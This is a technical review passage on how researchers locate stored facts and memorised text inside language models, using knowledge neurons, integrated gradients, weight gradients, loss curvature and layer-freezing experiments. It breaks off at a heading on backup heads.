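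Judging by their reported running time, Dai and colleagues almost certainly scaled all the neurons in a layer together rather than one at a time. They needed 13.3 seconds on average for a fact with nine prompts. A separate 20-step path for each of 36,864 neurons on nine prompts would require about 6.6 million gradient calculations, or half a million per second, which is implausible for BERT on the graphics cards they used. Scaling whole layers would require only 2,160 backward passes, because each pass would cover 3,072 neurons.

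Earlier methods for scoring hidden neurons also let many neurons change at once. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) gradually moves the network's input from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, and credits each neuron with the part of the output's change that flows through it. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) computes such a score faster. At each step, it multiplies the output's gradient with respect to a neuron by how much that neuron has changed since the previous step, while the rest of the layer changes too.

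When neurons have overlapping effects, their scores depend on whether the experimenter varies them one at a time or together. Suppose the answer's probability depends on two neurons in one layer according to P = 1 − e^(−(w₁ + w₂)), and both activations are 3. The probability is 0.998, and zeroing either neuron lowers it only to 0.950. Each neuron therefore scores about 0.05 if it is varied while the other stays at 3. If both rise from zero together, each scores 0.50, and the two scores add up to the whole probability. Varying them together shows that the pair is important, which the one-at-a-time scores miss, but the resulting scores no longer predict the effect of zeroing a single neuron.

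### What suppression and amplification did in BERT

Most of the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found were in BERT's top layers. They tested each fact's knowledge neurons by setting their activations to zero and, in a separate test, doubling them. For comparison, they repeated the selection procedure with activation as the score, which picks out the most active neurons rather than those that most influence the answer.

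| | Knowledge neurons | Most active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when zeroed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes in probability are relative. If "Dublin" had a probability of 50 per cent, an average drop of 29.03 per cent would leave it at 35.5 per cent, and it would probably still be BERT's answer. This is a large effect for four neurons, about one in 9,000, but it leaves more than two thirds of the answer's probability in place.

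An open-source project called *knowledge neurons* independently replicated the experiments on a slightly different version of BERT and found similar results. Suppressing the neurons affected "unrelated" prompts slightly more than in the original study, possibly because some of these prompts expressed the same fact.

The comparison in the table is weaker than it looks. Since the score estimates how much the answer depends on a neuron, zeroing the highest-scoring neurons should lower the answer's probability whether or not they store anything. Dai and colleagues do not describe testing the neurons on phrasings other than those used to choose them. Their baseline also ignores the answer, so beating it does not show that integration improves on a plain gradient. Zeroing and doubling the neurons have effects of similar size, which hints that integration may often make little difference. If most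 knowledge neurons were saturated, doubling them would change the answer much less than zeroing them.

A commenter named Paul raised related doubts in *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers*, an online discussion of the paper's first version. Paul suspected that any reasonable attribution method would have found neurons like these. Paul was also unimpressed by the gain from doubling their activations, since one would expect it from any neurons that happen to have a large gradient on those prompts. If the neurons retrieved a stored fact, increasing their output would be somewhat less likely to help so much.

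Dai and colleagues also tested their neurons on web text that they had not used to choose them. For each fact, they collected up to ten passages that named both the subject and the answer, and blanked out the answer. The fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these passages. On passages that named only the subject, with a random word blanked out, the average was 0.019, and on random text it was −0.018. The two neurons found for the Irish fact had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and 1.27 on one that called it an iconic destination.

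This is better evidence because it shows that the neurons respond to the relation in sentences unlike the templates, but it does not show that they respond to the particular fact. When the missing word is an answer such as "Dublin", the blank usually has to be filled by a name, which is seldom true when the missing word is random, so a neuron that detects a missing city would also respond more strongly to the first group of passages. A comparison with passages about the capitals of other countries would have separated the two explanations. The overlap figures help a little. Two facts with the same relation share an average of 1.23 of their about four neurons, and those shared neurons can represent at most the relation. The other three or so might be specific to the fact.

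### The same search finds grammar

What the method finds besides facts bears on whether it finds knowledge. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search in BERT on the English grammar rule that "this" and "that" go before singular nouns and "these" and "those" before plural ones. They took 1,000 sentences containing one of these words and extracted 283 distinct determiner-noun pairs, such as "those horses". They then placed each pair in all 1,000 sentences and searched for neurons behind the choice of determiner, as Dai and colleagues had done for "Dublin".

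The search found two neurons. One, in the tenth layer, appeared for every pair with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". The other, in the eleventh layer, appeared for 93 per cent of pairs with "this" and 75 per cent of pairs with "that", but for no plural pairs. Grammatical number was as localised as facts by the measures Niu and colleagues used, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

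Zeroing the plural neuron consistently lowered the probability of plural words, including words not used in the search, such as "both", "several" and "various". It raised the probability of most singular ones. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and only roughly matches the grammatical rule.

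Suppressing the neurons also rarely changed BERT's choice between the two determiners. Niu and colleagues report the effect for four groups of sentences. In the group with the largest drop, BERT ranked the correct determiner above the incorrect one in 100 per cent of sentences before the intervention and 94.8 per cent afterwards. The smallest drop was 2.0 points. They argue that the neurons hold patterns of word use, which they decline to call knowledge, and that the rest of the network determines the final choice.

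The 5.2 per cent figure is limited evidence against localisation because it counts only changed answers, and so misses any drop in probability that leaves the top answer in place. Dai and colleagues never said that suppression alone would usually change the answer. Finding a neuron for plurals also does not rule out neurons for capitals, since one network could have both.

The objection about co-occurrence is harder to answer. "Ireland", "capital" and "Dublin" often appear together in ordinary text, so a neuron that encoded only this co-occurrence would score highly on every phrasing that contains the first two words. It would also respond most strongly to web passages that call Dublin the capital. Niu and colleagues think a model that knows a fact should treat equivalent statements alike, for example by connecting a person's field of work with the name of the occupation. Suppressing a neuron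 and measuring the probability of one word does not test that.

### Different phrasings, different neurons

Dai and colleagues assumed that all phrasings of a fact share the neurons that store it, and discarded the neurons that appeared for only a few. *Knowledge Localization* tests this assumption in three left-to-right models: GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. For each fact, Chen, Cao and their co-authors found the knowledge neurons of every phrasing separately and calculated a consistency score:

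consistency = (neurons found for more than one phrasing) / (neurons found for any phrasing)

Suppose three phrasings lead to the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {a, b, f}. Two of the six distinct neurons, a and b, appear in more than one set, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. This measure is lenient. If a neuron had to appear in all three sets, only a would count and the score would be 0.17.

The researchers then divided the facts into consistent and inconsistent ones at a fixed threshold. These are the results when they used the method of Dai and colleagues to find the neurons:

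| Model | Inconsistent facts | Average score of consistent facts | Average score of inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 84% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The percentages depend on the threshold. They became 59, 79 and 77 per cent when an algorithm chose the threshold that best separated the two groups. The difference between the groups was highly statistically significant, but that adds nothing because the score defines the groups. The scores are more informative, averaging about 0.13 over all facts in GPT-2, 0.11 in LLaMA2-7b and 0.05 in LLaMA3-8b. In LLaMA3-8b, only about one in twenty of the neurons found for any phrasing is also found for a second. Even the facts that count as consistent share few neurons across phrasings.

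Changing a single word in the prompt sometimes changes which neurons integrated gradients identifies. In GPT-2, the neurons found for the fact that the politician Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor differed depending on whether the prompt used "has" or "holds" to describe his position. For the fact that Suleiman I was a shah, the same change had little effect on which neurons were found.

Low consistency could be an artefact of the search. The search counts a neuron at 21 per cent of the highest score but not one at 19 per cent, so small fluctuations would change the list if many neurons had similar scores. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by using two other attribution methods. In LLaMA3-8b, all three methods classed the same 77 per cent of facts as inconsistent. But the other two methods also select neurons by a cut-off, so the agreement does not rule out an artefact.

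Their interventions are more convincing. They zeroed the weights of the neurons identified for one phrasing and measured whether the model lost the answer for that phrasing and for others. In LLaMA3-8b, erasure had a success score of 0.34 on the original phrasing of inconsistent facts, but only 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the two scores were 0.28 and 0.30. If the neurons identified for each phrasing were an arbitrary sample from one common store, erasing them should have affected other phrasings about as much as the original. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings together raised the score on the other phrasings of inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also seriously damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text.

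Chen and colleagues conclude that knowledge neurons often belong to a query rather than a fact, and propose that attention selects which neurons become active. When they suppressed the attention scores that were high on a given prompt, the activations of that prompt's knowledge neurons fell markedly. The activations of random neurons and of neurons belonging to other phrasings changed little.

A localist could accept all this and say that the model has several small stores for one fact, each reached by different wording. Some of the same researchers had already reported "degenerate" knowledge neurons, which hold the same fact redundantly. But the claim of several stores is weaker than the original claim, because no short list of neurons would then be enough to find or remove the fact. It also leaves open whether the neurons hold the fact or only help translate a particular wording into an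 answer that comes from elsewhere.

### Routing neurons in GPT-2

A neuron can be influential because it affects almost every prediction the model makes. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) studied the last of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and, before looking at facts, identified 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as "routing" neurons. Seven of them are active on more than three quarters of all tokens, and together these seven indicate how predictable the text is. The other 20 include one group that favours common function words such as "the" and "in", one that lowers the scores of wrong candidates, and one that responds to boundaries between clauses and paragraphs.

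Balogh then applied integrated gradients to 20 factual prompts and listed the 20 highest-scoring neurons in this layer for each. On average, 7.3 of them were routing neurons, compared with 20 × 27/3,072, or 0.18, expected from random selection. Balogh acknowledges that some enrichment was inevitable, because routing neurons are influential by definition and the method selects influential neurons. More surprisingly, the same neurons recurred across unrelated facts. Eight of them each appeared for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or the chemical symbol for gold, so they cannot identify a particular fact.

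Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas Dai and colleagues found that it fell. The probability rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Balogh's explanation is that attention has already brought the answer to the final position and these neurons then shift probability towards function words, so zeroing them removes competition from those words. In Balogh's view, a high integrated gradients score shows that a neuron influences the answer, not that it stores it.

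The result is odd if we take the formula literally. A positive score would then mean that zeroing the neuron by itself lowers the answer's probability, so 20 neurons that each raise the probability would have to lower it as a group. A likelier explanation is that the neurons were ranked by the absolute size of their scores, which would mix neurons that lower the answer's probability with those that raise it. Balogh does not say whether the ranking used signed scores or absolute size.

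The other explanation is that all the neurons in the layer changed together along the path. Suppose two neurons have activations w₁ and w₂, and the probability of the answer is P = 0.4 + 0.4w₁ − 0.6w₁w₂. When both activations are 1, the probability is 0.2. The gradient with respect to w₁ is 0.4 − 0.6w₂. As both activations rise from 0 to 1, this gradient falls from 0.4 to −0.2, with an average of 0.1, so the first neuron's score is 0.1. Yet zeroing that neuron raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, because it lowers the probability when the second neuron's activation is 1.

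Balogh's experiment also omits the original method's comparison across different phrasings of the same fact. It kept the top 20 neurons in the last layer for each prompt separately, so it would return 20 neurons even if that layer contributed nothing to the answer. Comparing phrasings would not have removed neurons that respond to everything, however, because they would appear for every phrasing. Such neurons seem not to have been a problem for Dai and colleagues in BERT, where knowledge neurons hardly overlapped between relations. Balogh's neurons look more like the baseline used by Dai and colleagues, in which facts with different relations shared about half of their neurons.

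### BERT and left-to-right models

The contrast between BERT and GPT-2 may reflect a real difference between the two kinds of model. In BERT, the words and punctuation after the blank limit what can fill it. In "The capital of Ireland is [blank].", a function word such as "the" would not complete the sentence. In GPT-2, the text ends after "is", so "the" is a good continuation, as in "the city of Dublin". Neurons that favour function words therefore affect the probability of "Dublin" much more in GPT-2 than they would in BERT. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts.

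BERT and left-to-right models may also look up the answer at different positions. At the blank, BERT can draw on both the subject and the relation from the first layer onwards, so its MLPs could combine the two and look up the answer there. In a left-to-right model, tracing places much of the lookup at the subject's last token, and Chughtai and colleagues found that the MLPs at the final position mostly boost answers of the right type. Yet the *knowledge neurons* project, which extends the method to GPT-2 and similar models, searches the final position by default. It could easily miss the neurons that retrieve the fact and return ones that deal with the relation or the wording.

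This would also help to explain why Dai and colleagues found their neurons near the top of BERT while causal tracing in GPT-2 XL pointed to the middle layers, since the two studies examined different positions as well as different models. But this difference does not show that knowledge neurons are a general feature of language models. Niu and colleagues cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons in GPT-J, a left-to-right model, produced the intended new answer in only 11.34 per cent of cases on one dataset and 1.66 per cent on another. For T5-XL, which reads the whole prompt in both directions before answering, the figures were 22.51 and 47.86 per cent.

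A different way of choosing neurons does show that a few can matter a great deal in left-to-right models. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, scored each MLP neuron by how much adding its output to the residual stream at that layer would raise the log-probability of the answer. Setting the weights of ten selected neurons to zero for each prompt cut the average probability of the correct answer from 7.1 to 3.4 per cent in GPT2-large, which has 184,320 MLP neurons, and from 21.5 to 9.2 per cent in Llama-7B, which has 352,256. Zeroing the ten most active neurons instead slightly raised the probability in both models.

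These relative drops are larger than those Dai and colleagues found in BERT, and they show that Balogh's result does not hold for every way of selecting neurons in a GPT-style model. But Yu and Ananiadou chose new neurons for each prompt, so the test does not show that the same ten matter when someone rephrases the question. Their score also favours neurons that write the answer directly to the output. Yu and Ananiadou found that neurons in earlier layers help activate these, and that many neurons contribute to each answer.

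### What a high score establishes

A high score under the one-neuron formula means that zeroing that neuron would lower the probability of a particular answer on a particular prompt. Of the three senses of localisation, this is evidence for the causal one, specifically that the neuron is necessary for part of the answer's probability. If the experimenter scaled a whole layer instead, a high score shows only that the answer was sensitive to the neuron on average as the layer went from silent to fully active. A separate ablation is needed to show what the neuron does at full strength.

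Neither version shows what a neuron represents. A neuron that detects Ireland, one that detects questions about capitals and one that makes nouns more likely than "the" could all have the same high score for "Dublin". Researchers can tell them apart by using several phrasings of the original question and contrasting prompts, such as ones about France's capital and Ireland's currency. Dai and colleagues came closest to such a test. They found that facts with different relations shared almost no neurons in BERT, but they did not report which of the remaining neurons also mattered for other facts about the same subject.

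## What weight gradients show about how facts are written

Integrated gradients uses gradients with respect to activations, which show what matters for an answer on a particular prompt. Training instead uses gradients with respect to weights, which bear on how a fact gets into the network.

A weight gradient can be large where the activation gradient is zero. Suppose a neuron with activation a adds a × w to the score of "Dublin", where w is a weight. The gradient with respect to the activation is w, and the gradient with respect to the weight is a. If a = 2 and w = 0, the neuron adds nothing to the score and its activation gradient is zero, but its weight gradient is 2, so training would readily change w. A large weight gradient therefore shows where a small change to the weights would affect the answer, though the model may not yet store anything about Dublin there.

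### The outer product

Consider one linear layer and one token. The layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to give an output z, so that z_i is the sum of W_ij x_j over all j. The weight W_ij affects only z_i, and its effect is proportional to x_j. If L is the loss and δ_i is the gradient of L with respect to z_i, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i x_j, or for the whole matrix, ∂L/∂W = δxᵀ

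The vector δ is the error signal that training passes back from the layers above. The outer product δxᵀ is the matrix containing every entry of δ multiplied by every entry of x. If x = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1), its rows are (3, 6) and (−1, −2).

One step of training with learning rate η subtracts ηδxᵀ from W. If the layer then receives some other input q, its output is

(W − ηδxᵀ)q = Wq − η(x · q)δ

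The step adds one entry to a key-value memory of the kind that Meng and colleagues described, with x as the key and −ηδ as the value. It changes nearly every weight in the matrix slightly, but these two vectors specify the whole change. So even one newly written fact can be called distributed if we count weights and compact if we count directions. Because of the term x · q, the change also affects other prompts whose inputs resemble x.

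The gradient for a prompt with n tokens is a sum of n such products. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million weights, but ten pairs of vectors fully describe its gradient for a ten-token prompt. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) checked this on 100 prompts in GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. In every layer but the last, the gradient needed exactly one pair per token in more than 98.5 per cent of cases. In the last layer it needed only one pair in total, because no later attention layer can carry MLP outputs from other positions to the final token. Updates in real training are less simple, because training averages over many texts and usually rescales the update for each weight separately.

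### Reading a gradient as words

The error signal starts at the model's output, where the error for each token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the desired answer. If a model gives "Dublin" 84 per cent, "Cork" 11 and "London" 4, and we train it to answer "Cork", the errors are 0.84, −0.89 and 0.04. Passing these errors back through the output layer gives a sum of the three tokens' vectors, weighted by the errors. Training subtracts this sum, so it adds the vector for "Cork" and subtracts the one for "Dublin". The residual stream carries the same signal back to every earlier layer, where it mixes with signals from the layers in between.

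Katz and colleagues translated gradients into words by comparing the gradients' vectors with the model's vocabulary. They found that an update changes each of an MLP's two matrices differently, and called the combination "imprint and shift".

The imprint changes the matrix of detecting vectors. Training adds a multiple of the layer's input x to each neuron's detecting vector or subtracts one from it. When the model processes the same prompt again, neurons that promote the new answer receive more input and neurons that suppress it receive less.

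The shift affects the matrix of vectors that the neurons write. For a neuron with activation a, training adds −ηaδ to its vector. On the same prompt, this addition is multiplied by a again, so the neuron's output changes by −ηa²δ. Since a² is positive for any nonzero a, every active neuron moves the output towards the new answer, even if its activation is negative.

In one of the paper's examples, an edit makes GPT2-medium complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris" instead of "Barcelona". In layer 14, the vector imprinted at "for" was closest to the tokens "Team" and "team", and the one at "plays" was closest to "football" and "golf". The shift at "for" promoted "Paris" and "Copenhagen". In Llama2-7B, the same edit also removed "Barcelona" and "Argentina". At "for", the update seems to make the model write "Paris" where a team should come next.

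The update at the subject is harder to interpret. In GPT2-medium, the error signal at "Messi" was as large as the one at "for", and about two and a half times as large as at any other token, but it promoted word fragments such as "igmat" and "tain". Katz and colleagues suspect that updates at the subject change information that attention later moves to the final token. Translating updates into vocabulary is also least reliable in the early layers, where the updates at the subject are largest.

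Across many prompts in GPT-2 XL, the error signals were large at the subject's tokens in the first layers and at the last token in about the second quarter of the layers. They were close to zero almost everywhere else. Causal tracing identifies the same two token positions, but it puts the late site around layer 32 of 48, well above the second quarter. The error signals alone also don't show how much training writes at each place, because the size of a write is the length of the error signal δ times the length of the layer's input x, and Katz and colleagues found no correlation between the two lengths.

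They also tested whether the shift alone can change an answer. They ran the prompt once, recorded the neuron activations x at the last token in one MLP layer, and added ηexᵀ to the matrix of written vectors, where e is the new answer's token vector. This needs no gradient. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer to the original prompt 99.4 per cent of the time, the same rate as the rank-one editing of Meng and colleagues. On paraphrases it succeeded only 41.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.9 per cent for rank-one editing. The formula would predict this drop, because the key is taken from the end of the prompt, where a different wording can produce a quite different x.

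### Placing a fact where the gradient is largest

If gradients show where training would write a fact, the largest gradient might show where the fact is. Feigenbaum, Arpit and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Arbitrary Propositions in LLMs without Subject Labels*, turned this idea into a method called Gradient Tracing. They asked Vicuna-7b, a 32-layer chat model, whether statements such as "France is located in Europe" were true or false, and computed gradients of the loss

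L = 1 − P(desired answer) + P(undesired answer)

where the desired answer is the opposite of the one they want to change. The method attributes the fact to the layer and token where the gradient norm of the MLP, meaning the length of its gradient vector, is largest. It takes one backward pass and, unlike causal tracing, does not require anyone to mark the subject first.

The method's results mostly agree with those of causal tracing about which token matters. When Feigenbaum and colleagues excluded the last token of the statement, the largest gradient in the first layer fell on the subject's last token in about 73 per cent of cases and on an earlier subject token in another 19 per cent. That is impressive for a method that is not told which tokens are the subject, but subjects take up a good part of such short statements, and the researchers give no random baseline.

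Causal tracing and weight gradients point to different layers. Causal tracing places its early site in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, whereas the gradient norm in Vicuna was largest in the first layer and fell almost steadily from there. This decline may have little to do with facts, because a change to an earlier layer has more later layers through which it can affect the answer. If the gradient norm declines in the same way for sentences that state no fact, the largest gradient cannot be used to identify the layer where a fact is stored.

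Weight gradients and causal tracing also give different results for the subject's earlier tokens, which have no important role in causal tracing. Feigenbaum and colleagues applied a version of rank-one editing in the third layer, at whichever token had the largest gradient. When that token was an earlier part of the subject, the edit carried over to 99.6 per cent of rephrased statements in one of their datasets, about the same as for the last subject token. When the token was outside the subject, the figure was 49.9 per cent. These results show that the whole subject is a good place to write a fact, but not that the model already stores the fact there.

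### Paragraphs learned by heart

A paragraph that a model can recite is in some ways a better test case than a fact, because researchers can check that it was in the training data and a single rephrasing cannot substitute for it. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers. Given the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 442 of them. The study compared these with 12,422 paragraphs for which the model got at most the first ten tokens right.

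The researchers computed the gradient of the loss on the continuation and recorded the largest absolute value in each component of each layer. Gradients were larger overall for paragraphs the model had not memorised. This follows from the error formula, because a model that already gives the right token a probability near 1 has almost no error to pass back. The informative difference was that memorised paragraphs had gradients spread across many layers and components, but with relatively more in the lower layers.

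Stoehr and colleagues then tried to remove the paragraphs from the model. Their training objective raised the loss on a memorised paragraph and penalised any change in the model's predictions on other paragraphs. They ran ten training steps, updating either all the weights, only the 0.1 per cent with the largest gradients, or a random 0.1 per cent.

Tuning only the high-gradient weights removed more of the memorised text than tuning all the weights, and did less damage to other paragraphs. Tuning randomly chosen weights failed. Replacing the memorised paragraph with a different continuation was harder than removing it, and tuning the high-gradient weights worked about as well for this as tuning all the weights.

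This is weaker evidence for localisation than it looks because, as with knowledge neurons, the way of selecting the weights favours this result wherever the model stored the text. A tenth of a per cent of this model is also on the order of 100,000 weights, spread over several layers. The success measure counts correct tokens only up to the first mistake, so a model that gets the first token wrong scores zero even if it could have continued correctly from the second.

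One attention head in layer 1 did stand out. It attends mainly to rare words, which matter a great deal for recitation. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, cut the number of correctly recited tokens by 45. The head may help the model identify the paragraph, while other components produce the text. Stoehr and colleagues also report finding different components with activation patching than with gradients.

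Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked memorisation during the training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At successive checkpoints, they simulated a training step that included a memorised text and estimated how much each weight's change lowered the loss on that text. Weights throughout the model contributed, but the contributions were largest in the lower layers. The text's own updates matched its gradient best in the MLPs.

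Eichin and colleagues then zeroed the weights with the largest gradient contributions. The input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network, ranked highest at first. But zeroing them damaged the model's handling of ordinary text as fast as it damaged recitation, so Eichin and colleagues concluded that the embeddings' large contribution was a by-product of training, which means that in this case at least, a large gradient contribution did not indicate storage.

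Zeroing at most one in 50,000 of Pythia-1B's non-embedding weights stopped the model from reciting any of the 64 memorised texts in the sample, with little effect on the loss for other text. Most of these weights were in attention layers, even though the MLPs had the best-matching updates. In models with up to a billion parameters, intervening on a single attention head was enough.

If one head is necessary for dozens of unrelated texts, it is more likely to perform a step they all share than to store each of them. Eichin and colleagues describe a shared mechanism in the first layer that forms early in training. But *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that another group reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers, which is hard to reconcile with the texts being stored in the lowest ones.

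### Loss curvature

A gradient gives the slope of the loss. By the end of training, this slope is close to zero on average, so how much the loss rises when the weights are changed depends mainly on the curvature of the loss. A change of size ε in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hε². Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used curvature to separate weight directions that matter for many texts from those that matter for only a few.

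The outer-product form makes the calculation feasible. A simple direction in weight space is a matrix uvᵀ, which reads the input along v and writes to the output along u. For one token, the gradient along this direction is (u · δ)(v · x). A standard approximation called K-FAC takes the average square of this number as the curvature and treats its two factors as independent:

curvature of uvᵀ ≈ average of (u · δ)² × average of (v · x)²

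Merullo and colleagues collected these averages over about 20 million tokens and ranked the directions by the product.

Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because a slight change to the right weights spoils the memory. Yet the directions used for memorisation have low curvature when it is averaged over many examples. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its researchers' work, explains why. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for every example, while another has a curvature of 100 for one example in a thousand and zero for the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.1, so the direction that strongly affects one memory ranks far below the one that every example uses.

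The researchers kept the highest-ranked directions that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer open model. They chose these layers by searching for where the edit worked best against memorised text.

| Test | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Share retained (%) |
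|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| Facts from memory (Relations) | 74.9 | 64.4 | 86 |
| TriviaQA with the source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
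| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 108 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |

Recall of facts falls between recitation and reasoning. On TriviaQA, the edited model lost 17 per cent of its score when it had to remember the answer but only 5 per cent when it could read it, so the edit damaged something specific to recall. Arithmetic suffered more than facts. In one maths problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

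General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the fall in factual recall after the curvature edit. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off. BalancedSubnet made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than the curvature edit did, yet TriviaQA fell only to 76.6 per cent and PopQA to 77.9.

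Some facts were much more fragile than others. The score for naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent, while the score for a country's largest city hardly changed. The researchers ordered the relations by how often subject and answer occur together in training text, and the rarest relations lost the most. This ordering is only approximate, because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. The pattern still suggests that a model may hold common facts in directions that it also uses for much else, and rare facts in directions of their own. Whether a fact is distributed or localised might therefore depend on how common it is.

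The edit does not show where in the network facts are stored. It changed three of 32 layers, all well past the middle, so facts that survived may depend on other layers. For some facts that disappeared, the edit may have removed only a late step that turns stored information into an answer. Low-curvature directions are numerous and span multiple neurons. Merullo and colleagues think memorisation is probably highly distributed, and Goodfire describes memories' shared position in the curvature ranking as a signature that holds wherever they are in the model. The researchers also concede that a rarely used direction could belong to a precise general mechanism instead of a memory.

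### How the training text affects where a fact lands

All these methods start with a fact the model has already learned, but the text that teaches a fact also affects where the model stores it. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented 20 countries, their capitals, and 20 animals for which the capitals were famous, then trained existing models on these facts in two ways. Narrative text stated each fact directly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." Referencing text stated it indirectly, for example by saying that Copperton is green and two other cities are red and blue, and then that the capital of Andoria is green. Since all three cities appear alongside Andoria equally often, the model cannot learn the fact from which words occur together.

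Narrative and referencing training both taught LLaMA 3 8B to answer direct questions perfectly. When it had to pick the same answers from a list, it scored 58.2 per cent after narrative training and 98.8 per cent after referencing training. On questions that combined two of the new facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, the scores were 38.8 and 92.5 per cent. Models trained on narrative text also gave "Copperton" nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". This supports Niu and colleagues' objection that a model can complete a factual sentence from word co-occurrence alone.

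Zhang and colleagues then reset the weights to their values before this training, one layer after another, and watched when each ability disappeared. After narrative training, direct answers depended on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third of layers. After referencing training, both depended on the lowest third. A researcher who tested only direct completion, as most studies of factual recall do, could therefore locate co-occurrence statistics and miss the form of the fact that the model can reason with.

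Two studies from October 2026 also distinguish knowing a fact from being able to use it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* reports that the form of the training text sets what it calls a context state, which controls whether the model can later retrieve the fact. Changing that state during training changed how the model retrieved the fact afterwards. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* distinguishes "active" facts, which help a model infer new ones, from "inert" facts, which it can only recite. A model was more likely to generalise from a relation if simple linear methods could read that relation from its activations before further training. This predicted generalisation better than how well the model recalled the relation.

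*How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, reports the most direct test of where language models store new facts. They trained OLMo-7B on facts stating which of 20 cities each of 20 invented people lived in. They then tested it on implications, such as which language people speak in John Doe's city. The new fact is the first step of this reasoning, and the city's language, which the model had already learned, is the second. In a separate experiment, the new fact was the second step. The model learned to associate each city with a person, and then had to name the person associated with the city where a certain landmark stands.

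The researchers scored each question by the correct answer's rank among the possible answers, where 0 is perfect and about 9.5 is chance. They either trained the whole model and then restored some layers to their original weights, or froze those layers before training began.

| Layers kept at their original weights | Person's city | Implication (new fact first) | City's person | Implication (new fact second) |
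|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First two thirds, restored afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last third, restored afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| First two thirds, frozen in training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last third, frozen in training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

Unrestricted training wrote the new fact to both an early and a late site, and each supported a different kind of inference because the model needs the fact at different points in its computation. To get from John Doe to Japanese, the model must retrieve "Tokyo" early enough for later layers to look up the language. To get from a landmark to a person, it must first work out the city, so the new fact is useful only in layers after that step.

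This does not fully agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that usable facts are in the lowest third of the layers. Their two-step questions used new facts for both steps, and under Feng and colleagues' account, the second fact should have needed the later layers. The conflict may not be serious, because the studies used different models, divided the layers differently and taught only about 20 facts of each kind.

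The clearest result comes from Feng and colleagues, who froze the layers where training would have stored a fact. The model stored the fact elsewhere and recalled it just as well. With the first two thirds of its layers frozen, it still learned perfectly that John Doe lives in Tokyo, but it could no longer reliably use that fact to work out which language people speak in his city.

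## Backup routes to the same answer

Training can compensate for frozen layers, and a trained model can also compensate for a missing part within a single run. If an experimenter removes a part that normally helps produce an answer, later parts sometimes replace most of its lost contribution.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. Ablating either circuit alone changes nothing, but ablating both destroys the behaviour. An experimenter who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

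### Backup heads

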